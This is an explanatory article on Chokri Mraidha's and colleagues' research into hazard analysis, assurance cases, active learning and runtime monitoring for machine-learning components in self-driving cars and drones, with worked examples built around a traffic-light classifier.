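# Chokri Mraidha on safety engineering and certification for machine learning

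## What has Chokri Mraidha argued about the safety of machine learning?

Chokri Mraidha is a researcher at CEA List, a digital systems institute that belongs to the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) and Université Paris-Saclay. Mraidha works on the design of embedded systems, the computers inside cars, drones, medical devices and power plants. Since 2021, part of this work has dealt with machine learning, particularly how engineers can assess a vehicle or drone when some of its parts learned their behaviour from data.

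The problem is most acute in certification, where an independent assessor examines a system and its development records and decides whether it meets a standard. Assessors have decades of practice with software that people write line by line. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote, gives them far less to inspect. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, and an assessor can seldom check any one of them against a requirement.

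In their papers on the safety of machine learning, Mraidha and colleagues repeatedly argue that engineers should judge a learned component by the harm its errors can cause in the whole system, and that its development should leave evidence that an assessor can check.

The first claim is plainest in a position paper on traffic-light recognition, with Mraidha as the last of six authors. *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment* (Rajendran, Ollier et al., 2022) states that for a single component "one can not discuss safety as it is a system-level concept", but that engineers can ask what would follow for the car if the component got a particular image wrong. The six authors also reject the popular end-to-end design, in which learned models turn sensor data directly into driving commands, because they hold that nobody can feasibly certify the functional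 safety of such a black box. They assert this in one sentence without arguing for it, so it carries less weight than the rest, but it explains why they chose a modular car, in which the network has one narrow job and engineers can follow its errors downstream.

The best source for the second claim is CEA's advertisement for a doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Assurance Cases for Autonomous Adaptive Systems*, which lists Mraidha as thesis director. It defines an assurance case as a reasoned, auditable argument that a system has some critical property, given evidence about its context, design and implementation. Engineers usually build such a case once, before release. The doctoral project would keep revising it with data from the running system, because a system that learns and adapts can change in ways that invalidate the original assumptions. The advertisement is unsigned, so it is good evidence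 of what Mraidha was willing to supervise but weaker evidence of Mraidha's own opinions. INSTN's *Post-doctoral position in AI safety and assurance at CEA LIST*, an offer from the same laboratory, describes much the same task without mentioning Mraidha, so the laboratory as a whole seems to share this interest.

### From deadlines to training data

dblp's *Chokri Mraidha*, an entry in a public bibliography of computer science, lists 64 publications between 2003 and 2025. For most of that time the main subject was real-time systems, in which a correct answer that comes late counts as a failure. An airbag controller is an everyday case.

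The best example of this earlier work is Optimum, a method that Mraidha, Sara Tucci Piergiovanni and Sébastien Gérard described in *Optimum* (2011). It deals with schedulability, which is whether every task on a processor will finish by its deadline. Engineers can often calculate this if they know how long each task takes at worst and how often it recurs. The three researchers criticise the practice of building a model of the system from experience and only then looking for a test that fits it. Sometimes no suitable test exists, and sometimes the test shows, late and after much expense, that the design could never have met its deadlines. Optimum moves the timing analysis into early design. It relies on MARTE, an extension of the standard modelling language UML for real-time and embedded systems. Their 2014 book chapter, *Schedulability Analysis at Early Design Stages with MARTE*, presents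 Optimum as the first method of its kind for MARTE.

Mraidha also co-wrote papers that applied modelling to cars, including work on EAST-ADL, a language for describing a vehicle's electronics and software, and on AUTOSAR, the car industry's common software architecture. Some of this work already concerned safety. *A UML Model-Based Approach for Replication Assessment of AUTOSAR Safety-Critical Applications*, by Tucci-Piergiovanni, Mraidha and colleagues, extended the AUTOSAR modelling vocabulary so that engineers could predict whether a design can accommodate replication, which means running several copies of a program so that the function continues when one copy fails.

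Replication works differently when a component learns, because two copies of the same neural network on two healthy processors will give the same wrong answer to the same image. Image recognition is also harder to specify than timing. An engineer can write a deadline down as a number, but nobody has managed to define, in terms of pixels, what makes a red light the one that applies to this car. The older work's practice of looking for problems early in the design still applies to machine learning, though much of its mathematics does not.

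Mraidha's work turned to learned components in 2021 with a survey, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning Methods Toward Safe DL-Based Autonomous Systems*. In it, Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues reviewed ways of involving people while a deep-learning system trains, and argued that this can play a crucial part in reducing some of the system's safety problems. In a 2022 paper on driving, *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention*, they argued that people can help because safety is a complex notion, and people can give a training algorithm an understanding of it that the algorithm would otherwise lack.

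dblp lists nine papers through the end of 2023 that Mraidha coauthored on the safety or dependability of autonomous or learning systems. Prajit Rajendran is first author of five, mostly on choosing training data. Guillaume Ollier is first author of three, on hazard identification and on ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that a computer can process. Fabio Arnez is first author of the ninth, on managing dependability while a system runs. Over the same period, Mraidha also published on other topics, including the security of medical devices and the automatic design of neural networks. A 2025 preprint examines how storing an image-and-text model's numbers at lower precision affects its reliability.

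### Who signed what

All 64 entries have co-authors, and the most recent with Mraidha as first author is the 2014 chapter on schedulability. Mraidha is listed last on eight of the nine safety papers. In engineering, the last author is often the senior member of the team, but that position does not show who had which idea, so it is only fair to credit each argument to the paper and all its authors.

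Mraidha's colleagues have published stronger statements of their own. In *No Trust without regulation!*, François Terrier (2023), who has written with Mraidha since 2003, complains that AI researchers still pay too little attention to safety, regulation and standards, and argues that nobody can certify any level of safety without regulation and standards. Terrier is the sole author, so the paper does not show that Mraidha or the rest of the institute shares this view.

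As far as the record shows, Mraidha has not signed a workshop introduction. Several of the papers appeared at AI safety workshops attached to large conferences, chiefly SafeAI and AISafety, where organisers usually open the proceedings with a short statement of aims. dblp lists no such text or editorship under Mraidha's name, and Mraidha is not among the nine editors of the SafeAI 2022 volume, which contains the driving paper by Rajendran and colleagues. General searches found no talks or interviews, though a talk at a small workshop could easily go unrecorded.

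*The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, an introduction to the workshop by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), lists Mraidha as a reviewer on the programme committee. Two of its ten authors, Huascar Espinoza and Fabio Arnez, have written papers with him. The committee included members from Renault, Audi, BMW, Thales and NVIDIA as well as universities, and one keynote speaker presented a certification case study from aviation. At least two reviewers read each paper, and the committee accepted eight of eleven. Workshops of this kind exist partly to air early ideas. The traffic-light paper of 2022, for example, describes a planned experiment that had not yet been run.

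John McDermid of the University of York, another of the 2024 organisers, has published a view close to the one in Mraidha's joint papers. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that engineers can keep their existing safety processes for autonomous systems but must add new methods, above all where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Mraidha and his co-authors are similarly conservative, starting from the procedures that car and aircraft engineers already use and looking for the places where a learned component does not fit.

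### One junction, two ways to fail

One example illustrates most of the vocabulary used in those procedures. A self-driving car is travelling through a town. A camera behind the windscreen films the road. A classifier, here a neural network, takes each picture and outputs red, amber or green. A planner, which is ordinary hand-written software, uses that output to decide whether to brake. The car reaches a junction in the rightmost lane, about to go straight on, with a green signal for traffic turning left and a red signal for traffic going straight both in view.

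The scene adapts one from the position paper on traffic lights, with specific colours added. Rajendran and colleagues observe that a person can see that a car in that lane could not turn left, so only the straight-ahead signal counts. A classifier may not have learned this understanding of traffic from its training. Suppose it outputs green.

The car now enters the junction against a red light, which is the hazard, a potential source of harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines harm as injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society will tolerate in that setting. That level is never zero, and it differs between, say, a commercial flight and a military one.

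On these definitions, the danger of the classifier's mistake depends on the situation. At an empty junction it hurts nobody. If the car also has radar, which cannot tell red from green but can detect a lorry crossing ahead, the planner may still brake in time. The position paper also makes severity depend on the direction of the mistake. Two classifiers that each misread ten of 1,000 test images are both 99% accurate, but they are not equally safe if one mistakes green lights for red and the other mistakes red for green. The first makes the car stop for no reason and risk a bump from behind, while the second can send it through a red light into crossing traffic.

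The same hazard can arise in two ways. In the first, the camera's sensor freezes, and the camera keeps sending a picture from ten seconds ago, when the straight-ahead signal was green. This is a problem of functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Engineers have good remedies for such faults. They can timestamp each picture, have the car reject any that is too old, and make it slow down when new ones stop arriving.

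In the other, the camera and processor work correctly and the picture is sharp and recent, but the network's training leads it to report the wrong lane's signal. Time stamps and other checks for broken parts will not catch this. Such hazards fall under the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, the subject of a second standard, ISO 21448. It covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a town centre. A common safeguard, a monitor that raises an alarm when the network is unsure, may also fail here. Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, point out that a network can be wrong and highly confident at once, in which case the monitor raises no alarm.

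One response is to limit where the car may drive itself. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and traffic, for which engineers designed an automated system. If the makers exclude junctions with separate signals for each lane, the wrong-lane error can no longer occur within the domain. But the car must then recognise such a junction before reaching it and hand over control or stop, and that recognition may well need another learned component.

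Whatever the makers choose, they have to persuade somebody else that it is enough. They use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assurance case in the CEA thesis topic is the same kind of document, but it can also cover other properties such as security. For the junction, the top claim might be that the car will not run red lights more often than some tolerable rate within its ODD. Narrower claims about stale pictures, signals for other lanes, and how the planner handles uncertainty would support it, each backed by test results or analyses. The National Academies stress that such a case holds only while the car works in surroundings like those its designers considered.

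Traceability means keeping recorded links from each hazard to its requirements, design elements and test evidence, so that an assessor who doubts a claim can follow it down to the evidence and back. For the frozen camera, the hazard links to a requirement on the age of pictures, the requirement to a few lines of code, and the code to a test that feeds it an old picture. For the wrong lane, the requirement is to respond only to the signal that governs the car's own lane, but no lines of code inside the network implement it, so the links have to run through the training images, the labels people gave them and the tests. If those 1,000 test images included no junction with two signals, the 99% figure is not evidence about this hazard, and only someone who had written the hazard down beforehand would know to check for one.

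## How does hazard analysis produce traceable requirements for a learned component?

Car makers record many hazards, such as running a red light, in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). This ISO 26262 procedure identifies hazardous events, rates their risk and sets a safety goal for each serious one. Engineers carry it out early, often before training any network, and it concerns the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

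### From a function to a safety goal

Engineers begin with an item definition, which states what system they are analysing and what it does. In the traffic-light example, the item consists of the camera, the classifier, the planner and the brakes. Its function is to stop the car at a red signal that governs the car's lane.

Engineers then list the ways in which this function can fail. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, give three prompts for this: omission, commission and incorrect. Here, omission means the car does not stop at a red light, commission means it stops at a green one, and incorrect means it stops too late and ends up beyond the line. A classifier that reads red as green, a frozen camera or a failed brake would each cause the omission, but the list does not need to include causes yet.

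Hawkins, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, describes a hazardous event as a hazard combined with a particular operational situation. Engineers next pair each failure with the situations the car will encounter and rate every pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, which is how often the car is in that situation, runs from E0 to E4 (situations that arise on almost every drive). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 (the driver and other people nearby can hardly avoid the harm).

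A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict development must be. If no rating is zero, adding the numbers gives the same result as the table: ten is ASIL D, the strictest level, nine is C, eight is B and seven is A. A sum below seven requires only ordinary quality management. The ratings here are illustrative.

| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
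|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car runs a red light into crossing traffic | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The same, with an attentive driver ready to brake | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Car stops at a green light with another car close behind | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| Car runs a red light at an empty junction | S0 | E4 | C3 | None |

Exposure describes the situation, not how often the component fails. A network that misreads one red light in ten gets the same rating as one that misreads one in a million. Engineers can therefore use HARA to determine how much care the component needs, but they need another method to determine how often it fails.

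The ratings are also easy to distort. An analyst could split the top row into separate events for low sun, heavy rain and a lorry coming from the left. Each of these is rarer than "crossing traffic", and if exposure falls from E4 to E2, ASIL D becomes ASIL B, although the junction is just as dangerous. Even careful analysts depend on judgement. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies HARA to camera-based perception and gives as its main limitation that the authors judged the risk levels themselves, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

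For the top row, the safety goal could be "The car shall not enter a junction while the signal governing its lane is red." This goal is rated ASIL D and does not mention a neural network.

### From the goal to the training data

The goal applies to the network because the car's planner relies on perception. Molloy and McDermid observe that the planner has to treat perception output as true, since it has no other source to check it against. Even a flawless planner will therefore drive into danger if that output is wrong enough. They call having such a wrong view of the world a hazardous internal system state. Analysts then write derived safety requirements to make these states less frequent or their consequences less severe.

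Calculating the car's stopping distance turns the goal into a requirement on the classifier. Suppose the car approaches at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the planner brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Braking to a stop takes 13.9² / (2 × 3), or about 32 metres. If the electronics take half a second to react, the car covers another seven metres. The planner must therefore have the right colour about 40 metres before the line.

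| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The car does not enter a junction while the signal governing its lane is red (ASIL D) |
| Component requirement | The classifier reports the colour of the governing signal at least 40 metres before the stop line |
| Data requirement | Training and test sets include junctions with several signals showing different colours, at 40 metres and beyond, and each label identifies the governing signal |
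| Test | On junctions absent from the training set, engineers count how often the classifier reports green when the governing signal is red |

With these links recorded, an assessor can trace the goal to the pictures. The data requirement should also cover lighting, because Hawkins notes that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. Engineers have to work out much of this themselves because ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, still lacks explicit support for managing datasets, according to Rabe (2026).

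A complete chain can still end in weak evidence. If the classifier makes no dangerous mistakes on 1,000 test pictures, the true error rate could be as high as three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes the pictures are independent, which successive frames from one approach to a junction are not. This would be a poor result for an ASIL D goal, and the engineers would need far more data or a second safeguard, such as a map that records which signal belongs to which lane.

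### Using operating conditions to find hazards

The hardest step for an autonomous car is probably pairing failures with situations. ISO 26262 suggests brainstorming, checklists, field studies and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail. According to guidance from the University of York, none of these has proved particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because there are so many varied situations. Developers of an ordinary car can rely on the driver to handle some unexpected situations. Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that without a driver's oversight, developers must be more confident that they understood the hazardous scenarios beforehand.

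Ollier, Razafindrabe, Adedjouma, Gerasimou and Mraidha address this problem in *Using Operational Design Domain in Hazard Identification for Automated Systems* (2022), where, as the title indicates, they use the ODD to identify hazards.

An ODD suits this purpose because engineers can write it as a finite list of conditions. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) builds one from statements that each compare an attribute with a value: the road type is motorway, pedestrians are absent, the speed is below 60 km/h. The car is inside its ODD while every statement is true.

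For the junction, engineers might choose four kinds of lighting, three kinds of weather, and either one signal or several. That makes 24 situations, and with three failures in each, there are 72 candidate events to rate. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number, so engineers soon need software to do the work.

In *Trusworthy Embedded AI*, a CEA lecture that cites the 2022 paper, Adedjouma (2023) shows how Mraidha's colleagues, including Ollier and Razafindrabe, automate parts of such a process. Engineers specify the ODD and derive logical scenarios from it, which give ranges of values, such as an approach speed of 30 to 50 km/h. They then derive concrete scenarios, which have a single value for each parameter, and run them in the driving simulator CARLA. This produces a set of simulated accidents with risk scores.

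The lecture also covers Papyrus for Robotics, a modelling tool in which engineers carry out HARA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. Fault tree analysis traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Keeping these analyses with the system model should help with traceability, because a hazard and the component behind it are then recorded in related models. But the tool's HARA follows a standard for industrial robots, so a car maker would still have to adapt it to ISO 26262.

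Adedjouma points out that many existing simulators have graphics and sensor models too crude to run a realistic perception network, and that they represent a perception failure as a period when the car detects nothing. At the junction, a missing colour is easier to handle than a wrong one, because a well-designed planner slows down when it receives no colour. A simulator that models only missing detections cannot produce the more dangerous failure, in which the planner receives the wrong colour.

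Generating scenarios automatically also requires an ontology, which Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, describes as a set of terms with their properties, relationships and definitions. For example, an ontology can record that a left-turn signal is a kind of traffic signal and that a lamp is part of a signal. If engineers add the rule that rain does not fall inside tunnels, software can reject scenarios that break the rule before anyone simulates them. According to *A pledge for safety-aware operational environment analysis*, most existing ontologies of public traffic are designed to support testing, although people in other roles also have to work with the ODD.

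Mraidha co-authored two papers on ontologies for safety work. One is *An Ontological Approach for the Dependability Analysis of Automated Systems*, by Ollier, Adedjouma and colleagues (2023). It is probably connected with the *Ontology Language for Dependability of Automated Systems*, a modelling language hosted by the open-source foundation Eclipse, though the project's page lists no authors. The language adapts an existing general-purpose ontology so that engineers can describe scenarios without logical contradictions. Its examples cover system specification, hazard identification and the design of a runtime monitor.

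### Assessing risk while the system runs

A HARA describes the risks that engineers expect at the design stage. Dynamic dependability management continues the assessment during operation by monitoring whether an automated system can still deliver its service at an acceptable risk. Mraidha co-authored two papers on this approach: *Skeptical Dynamic Dependability Management for Automated Systems* (Arnez, Ollier and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards an Ontological Methodology for Dynamic Dependability Management of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Ollier, Arnez and colleagues, 2023), which cites the first.

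A monitor for ordinary software can compare the program's behavior with its specification, but a neural network has no detailed specification. In the drone paper, Ollier and colleagues therefore have engineers specify the scenarios in which they will use the drone. The method starts at the specification stage and includes analyzing threats and identifying requirements. Engineers describe each scenario through state variables in an ontology language, then use the result to design a supervisor for the drone in flight. The supervisor accounts for uncertainty at every step from perception through planning to control.

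Uncertainty easily gets lost between the classifier and the planner. For example, a drone's classifier might find grass only slightly more likely than water below. If the planner receives only the label "grass", the drone descends, but if it also receives the uncertainty, the drone can stay in the air and look again. Ollier and colleagues illustrate their method on a drone use case, which is reasonable evidence that engineers can follow the steps. Showing that the supervisor prevents accidents would require comparing flights with and without it.

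*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) connects HARA with monitoring more directly. It uses HARA and fault trees to identify the operating conditions that matter most, then includes those conditions in estimates of the network's uncertainty. Suppose tests had shown that, at the junction, the answer "green" is wrong once in 1,000 times under cloud but once in 50 times in low sun. The network might report 97% confidence either way. A supervisor that also receives the position of the sun can slow the car down in low sun, so it offers some protection against errors that the network makes with high confidence, but only under conditions that the analysis covered.

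### Failures nobody listed

That restriction applies to every method that starts from an ODD. Shakeri mentions that some standards include the type of asphalt, while others omit it as too fine a detail. If an ODD omits an attribute, the analysis also misses the hazards that depend on it.

Czarnecki's work gives some idea of how many hazards people miss. The method in *Systematizing the Unusual* combines words such as "exploding" or "unsecured" with the entries of a road ontology to produce hazards such as an exploding manhole. The first pass, with help from GPT-4 and GPT-5, produced about 100 hazardous conditions. Czarnecki then searched for real recordings, mostly from the United States and Canada, and the catalogue grew to 347, so roughly 70% of the entries came from the recordings. A longer first pass might have found more of these, and the search concentrated on unusual events, so the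 percentage should not be taken as a general measure. It is still a strong reason to check a hazard list against real traffic before trusting it.

A person who sees a burning manhole can name it and add it to the ontology, but neural networks can also fail on patterns that no person would think to name. The analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues includes a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. A human driver would see the sticker as harmless decoration, and no ODD has an attribute for such a pattern.

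Molloy and McDermid's approach handles this better because it starts with perception errors and then looks for their causes. They adapt HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more" or "less" to the flow through a pipe, and illustrate their version with a partial analysis of automated lane keeping. A classifier with three possible answers can confuse them in only six ways, or it can give no answer or a late one. Analysts can list all of these failures in a few minutes, and the list will include "red read as green" whether the cause is low sun, a sticker or something nobody has discovered. They can then add a safeguard that works regardless of the cause, such as radar that detects crossing traffic.

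But engineers cannot tell from a list of wrong outputs which pictures to collect for the test. They still need the ODD for that, so the York method and the one in Mraidha's joint papers work best together.

Pavlitska and colleagues instead start from five known weaknesses of neural networks (poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness). They analyse each with both HARA and TARA, the threat analysis that car makers use for cybersecurity. TARA rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. These ratings suit the sticker better than HARA's exposure scale, because an attacker can choose the time and place. Using both analyses also changes some priorities. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, were rated a fairly low safety risk but a higher security risk, since an attacker could provoke them deliberately.

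Their safety goals are harder to use. For poor generalisation, the goal is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios. No engineer can collect a test set of everything the network has not seen, so the trace from hazard to evidence already fails at the safety goal. The red-light goal avoids this problem because it specifies one wrong action at one kind of place.

While a vehicle is on the road, engineers can also try to detect conditions that nobody named in advance. Adedjouma's lecture mentions a CEA monitor that uses uncertainty in a network's intermediate features to detect inputs unlike the network's training data. The lecture gives no detection rates. Such a monitor may also miss a misleading signal at an ordinary junction because the input resembles the training data, and then only a test designed for that junction would reveal the error.

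## How can safety analysis guide training and reveal a model's blind spots?

To build a test for that junction, someone has to find pictures of it and label them. A fleet of test cars can record millions of pictures, far more than people can label by hand. Active learning reduces the work by using an algorithm to choose which pictures people label. Engineers train a first network on a small labelled set, the algorithm uses that network to select the next batch, and the engineers retrain the network with the new labels. The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

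Most selection rules favour pictures that the network is unsure about or that look unlike its training data. In their 2022 position paper on traffic lights, Rajendran and colleagues argue that these rules overlook many pictures that matter for safety. They propose also asking labellers how ambiguous each picture is and how much harm a mistake could do.

### Four kinds of blind spot

Model blind spots are pictures for which the network's prediction is uncertain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is predictive entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to answer i. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of answers scales it from zero to one. A classifier that assigns 98% to red, 1% to amber and 1% to green scores about 0.10, while one that assigns them 40%, 35% and 25% scores about 0.98.

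Data blind spots are areas that the training set does not cover. If engineers trained the network only on daytime pictures, a night picture falls into a blind spot, and low entropy is then no reason to trust the answer. To find such pictures, Rajendran and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's output in a late layer over the training set. For a new picture, they calculate how many standard deviations each neuron's output lies from its mean, then average the results. The printed formula keeps the sign of each difference, so a neuron far above its mean can cancel out one far below. Taking absolute values would fix this.

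Human-identified blind spots are pictures whose interpretation requires knowledge the network may lack, such as which of two signals governs the car's lane. Safety blind spots are pictures where a mistake by the component could endanger the whole car. The wrong-lane junction is both, and the network may assign full confidence to its output there.

To find human-identified corner cases, annotators rate each picture's ambiguity on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The top step is reserved for corner cases "with safety implications", which mixes ambiguity with safety, since a highly ambiguous picture can still be harmless.

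Rajendran and colleagues argue that discarding every slightly ambiguous picture would make the training set less diverse. In a later study, *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), a pedestrian detector improved when the researchers left highly ambiguous pictures out of its training. That result is compatible with keeping slightly ambiguous pictures, but one of the selection rules in the position paper sends the most ambiguous pictures to annotators first, so it could spend much of the budget on pictures that make the network worse. This may be less of a problem for traffic lights than for pedestrians, because a person who studies the lanes can often settle which signal applies.

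### Scoring the harm

For safety blind spots, the annotator first estimates how bad the consequences would be if the car misread this light: negligible, light, severe or fatal. Each answer has a number, with zero for negligible. If the answer is above zero, the annotator says whether anything visible could make the light hard to identify, and further questions establish which factors are present. An expert has given each factor an exposure value, which the annotator does not see. The criticality score is then

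(Σ fₖ eₖ) × s

where fₖ is one if factor k is present and zero if not, eₖ is its exposure value, and s is the severity.

The paper gives no worked example, so the numbers here are invented. Severity runs from zero to three, and the exposure values are 0.5 for low sun, 0.3 for rain and 0.6 for a partly hidden lamp.

| Picture | Sum of exposure values | Severity | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light at a busy crossing, low sun and rain | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
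| Green light on a quiet road, low sun, rain and a partly hidden lamp | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Red light at an empty junction, partly hidden lamp | not asked | 0 | 0 |
| Red light at a busy crossing, clear view | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first two rows are ranked sensibly, with the dangerous picture above the merely difficult one. The last row is a problem because an error there could kill someone, yet the picture gets the same score as the empty junction. The formula treats a picture with no visible difficulty as one the network cannot get wrong, but networks do fail on pictures that people find easy, as with the sticker that hides a vehicle. The wrong-lane picture could also score zero, because the paper's examples of factors are bad weather and an obstructed or corrupted camera, and a second signal is neither. An expert could add it to the list, but only if they thought of it. Giving every picture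 a small minimum exposure value would be a simple fix.

"Exposure" here means the estimated chance that the network misreads the picture, whereas in a HARA it means how often the car is in the situation. A rare type of junction in low sun would therefore rate high here and low in a HARA, and an engineer who copied the value into a HARA would get the wrong ASIL. If engineers keep the two meanings separate, the position paper's values could help supply the error estimates that a HARA lacks.

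The severity ratings also have a weakness, because the annotator judges from a single picture without knowing the car's speed or whether its radar would catch the mistake. Rajendran and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the rest of the system, but this is a large omission because their paper calls safety a system-level concept.

They also propose a way to account for harm in the final test. In safety-weighted accuracy, a safety expert gives each picture a weight from one to four according to the risk of misreading it, and the score is the weight of the correctly classified pictures divided by the total weight. In an invented test set for the earlier two classifiers, which each misread ten of 1,000 pictures, 500 red lights have weight four and 500 green lights have weight one. The classifier that mistakes red for green scores 98.4%, and the one that mistakes green for red scores 99.6%.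 The measure ranks them correctly, but the gap is small. The weights come from the integrity levels of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, but each step up in level requires a roughly tenfold lower rate of dangerous failures, so weights of one to four understate the difference.

Since people cannot answer these questions for millions of pictures, a small second network would learn to predict their ratings and eventually take over the rating. Its mistakes would affect only which pictures people label, not how the car drives. However, its input would be features from inside the main classifier, so if the classifier has not learned to represent lanes, the second network will probably struggle to learn that lanes matter.

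### The missing experiment

Rajendran and colleagues planned to compare six rules for selecting pictures: random choice, entropy, distance from the training data, ambiguity, criticality, and an average of the last four. Volunteers would label traffic-light pictures in rounds, with the network retrained after each. One planned measure, query relevance, is circular because it checks whether the selected pictures have higher scores than the rest, using the same scores by which they were selected. Safety-weighted accuracy on a separate test set would be much more informative.

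The experiment seems never to have been published. The dblp page *Prajit T. Rajendran*, which runs to July 2024, lists no paper whose title suggests it, and the 2024 entries are all about online video. Mraidha's dblp page, which runs to January 2026, lists none either. The results could be in a thesis or an internal report. Without them, there is no evidence that criticality scores produce a safer classifier than entropy or even random choice would.

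### Looking for confident mistakes

In 2023 the group published two more active-learning papers, which kept entropy and distance but dropped the annotators' ratings. In one of them, Rajendran and colleagues present U3DAL (Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning), a method for detecting inputs on which a network is wrong but confident, known as unknown unknowns.

U3DAL reuses two numbers that active learning already calculates, a picture's entropy and its distance from the training data. It flags a picture when the entropy is below one threshold and the distance is above another. The reasoning is that low entropy means the network is confident, and it has no good grounds for confidence about a picture unlike its training data.

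The test used pictures of everyday objects instead of traffic. The researchers took 9,000 pictures in 15 classes from Mini ImageNet, a standard collection, and set 1,000 aside for validation. The network began with 1,000 labelled pictures and received the others one at a time until it had used 4,000 labels. After each round of training, U3DAL examined 759 pictures of the same 15 classes from ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. When the pictures to label were chosen at random, the final network correctly classified 51.6% of the validation pictures and 11.8% of the ImageNet-A pictures, compared with about 7% for guessing.

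The number of ImageNet-A pictures that U3DAL flagged depended on the thresholds. These are the counts for randomly chosen labels:

| | Distance above 0.5 | Distance above 0.6 | Distance above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy below 0.5 | 91 | 69 | 56 |
| Entropy below 0.6 | 116 | 85 | 68 |
| Entropy below 0.7 | 122 | 88 | 70 |

The best result, 122 pictures, is 16% of the set. Two common methods for finding anomalies flagged fewer. Local outlier factor, which looks for points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, flagged 33. Isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, flagged 23. U3DAL also flagged the most when labels were chosen by entropy (108 against 35 and 38) or by distance (104 against 44 for both).

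The experiment does not establish Rajendran and colleagues' conclusion that U3DAL outperforms the existing methods, because they never measured false alarms. They counted flags only on ImageNet-A, where every flag counts as a success. Loosening the thresholds can only add flags, so the loosest pair in the table did best, as expected. Thresholds loose enough to flag every picture would have scored a perfect 759. The two rival methods also have sensitivity settings, so without knowing how often each method flags ordinary pictures, nobody can tell whether U3DAL is better at picking out problem pictures or just flags more pictures of every kind. The 1,000 validation pictures would have been enough for a first check of the false alarm rate.

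False alarms matter a great deal when real problems are rare. Suppose a car takes 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are unknown unknowns, and a detector catches 16% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The detector would raise 16 useful alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The 5% is an assumption, since the true figure is unknown.

The counts also include some pictures that are not unknown unknowns. The network classified about 90 of the 759 correctly, and the algorithm does not check whether a flagged picture was among them. The entropy threshold of 0.7 is also not very strict. U3DAL rescales entropy to the range of values so far, so 0.7 admits any answer up to 70% of the way from the network's most confident to its least confident.

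A more basic limit is that U3DAL only detects pictures that look unfamiliar. The paper says that unfamiliar inputs are only a subset of unknown unknowns, so by its own definition the method cannot find the others. For example, U3DAL would miss the wrong-lane junction if it resembles the training data. The annotators' ratings in the earlier paper were meant for this kind of case, so it is a pity that the group dropped them.

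The second 2023 paper, *Stream-Based Active Learning with Adaptive Uncertainty and Diversity Thresholds* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023), casts some doubt on fixed thresholds. Its method adjusts the thresholds according to recent selections, so that neither too many nor too few examples are sent for labelling. The network performed about as well as the baseline with fewer labels, and the researchers judged fixed thresholds deficient. However, they tested the method on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and they aimed to save labels, so the result does not show that adaptive thresholds would catch more of a model's confident mistakes.

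### People in the training loop

People can also help while a network learns to drive. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the results, which is dangerous when an action could cause a crash. The 2021 review by Rajendran and colleagues lists three difficulties with human supervision. Training is long, so supervising it takes a lot of people's time. The situations people demonstrate may differ from those the system meets later. People also make mistakes in circumstances they did not foresee.

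Their 2022 method for safer exploration is meant to use that attention sparingly. According to slides by Rajendran and colleagues, training starts from a store of past data or human demonstrations. An algorithm picks out unusual examples, and a person sorts them into correct and erroneous. An emergency stop for a child, for example, is unusual but correct, so the driving system should learn from it. The erroneous examples help train a second model that predicts when something is about to go wrong.

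In the next phase, the system acts on its own, guided by those predictions. The slides show three variants. The system can choose the action with the lowest predicted risk, it can follow its own policy while a trusted overseer intervenes when necessary, or control can pass to whichever of the two seems less risky at the time.

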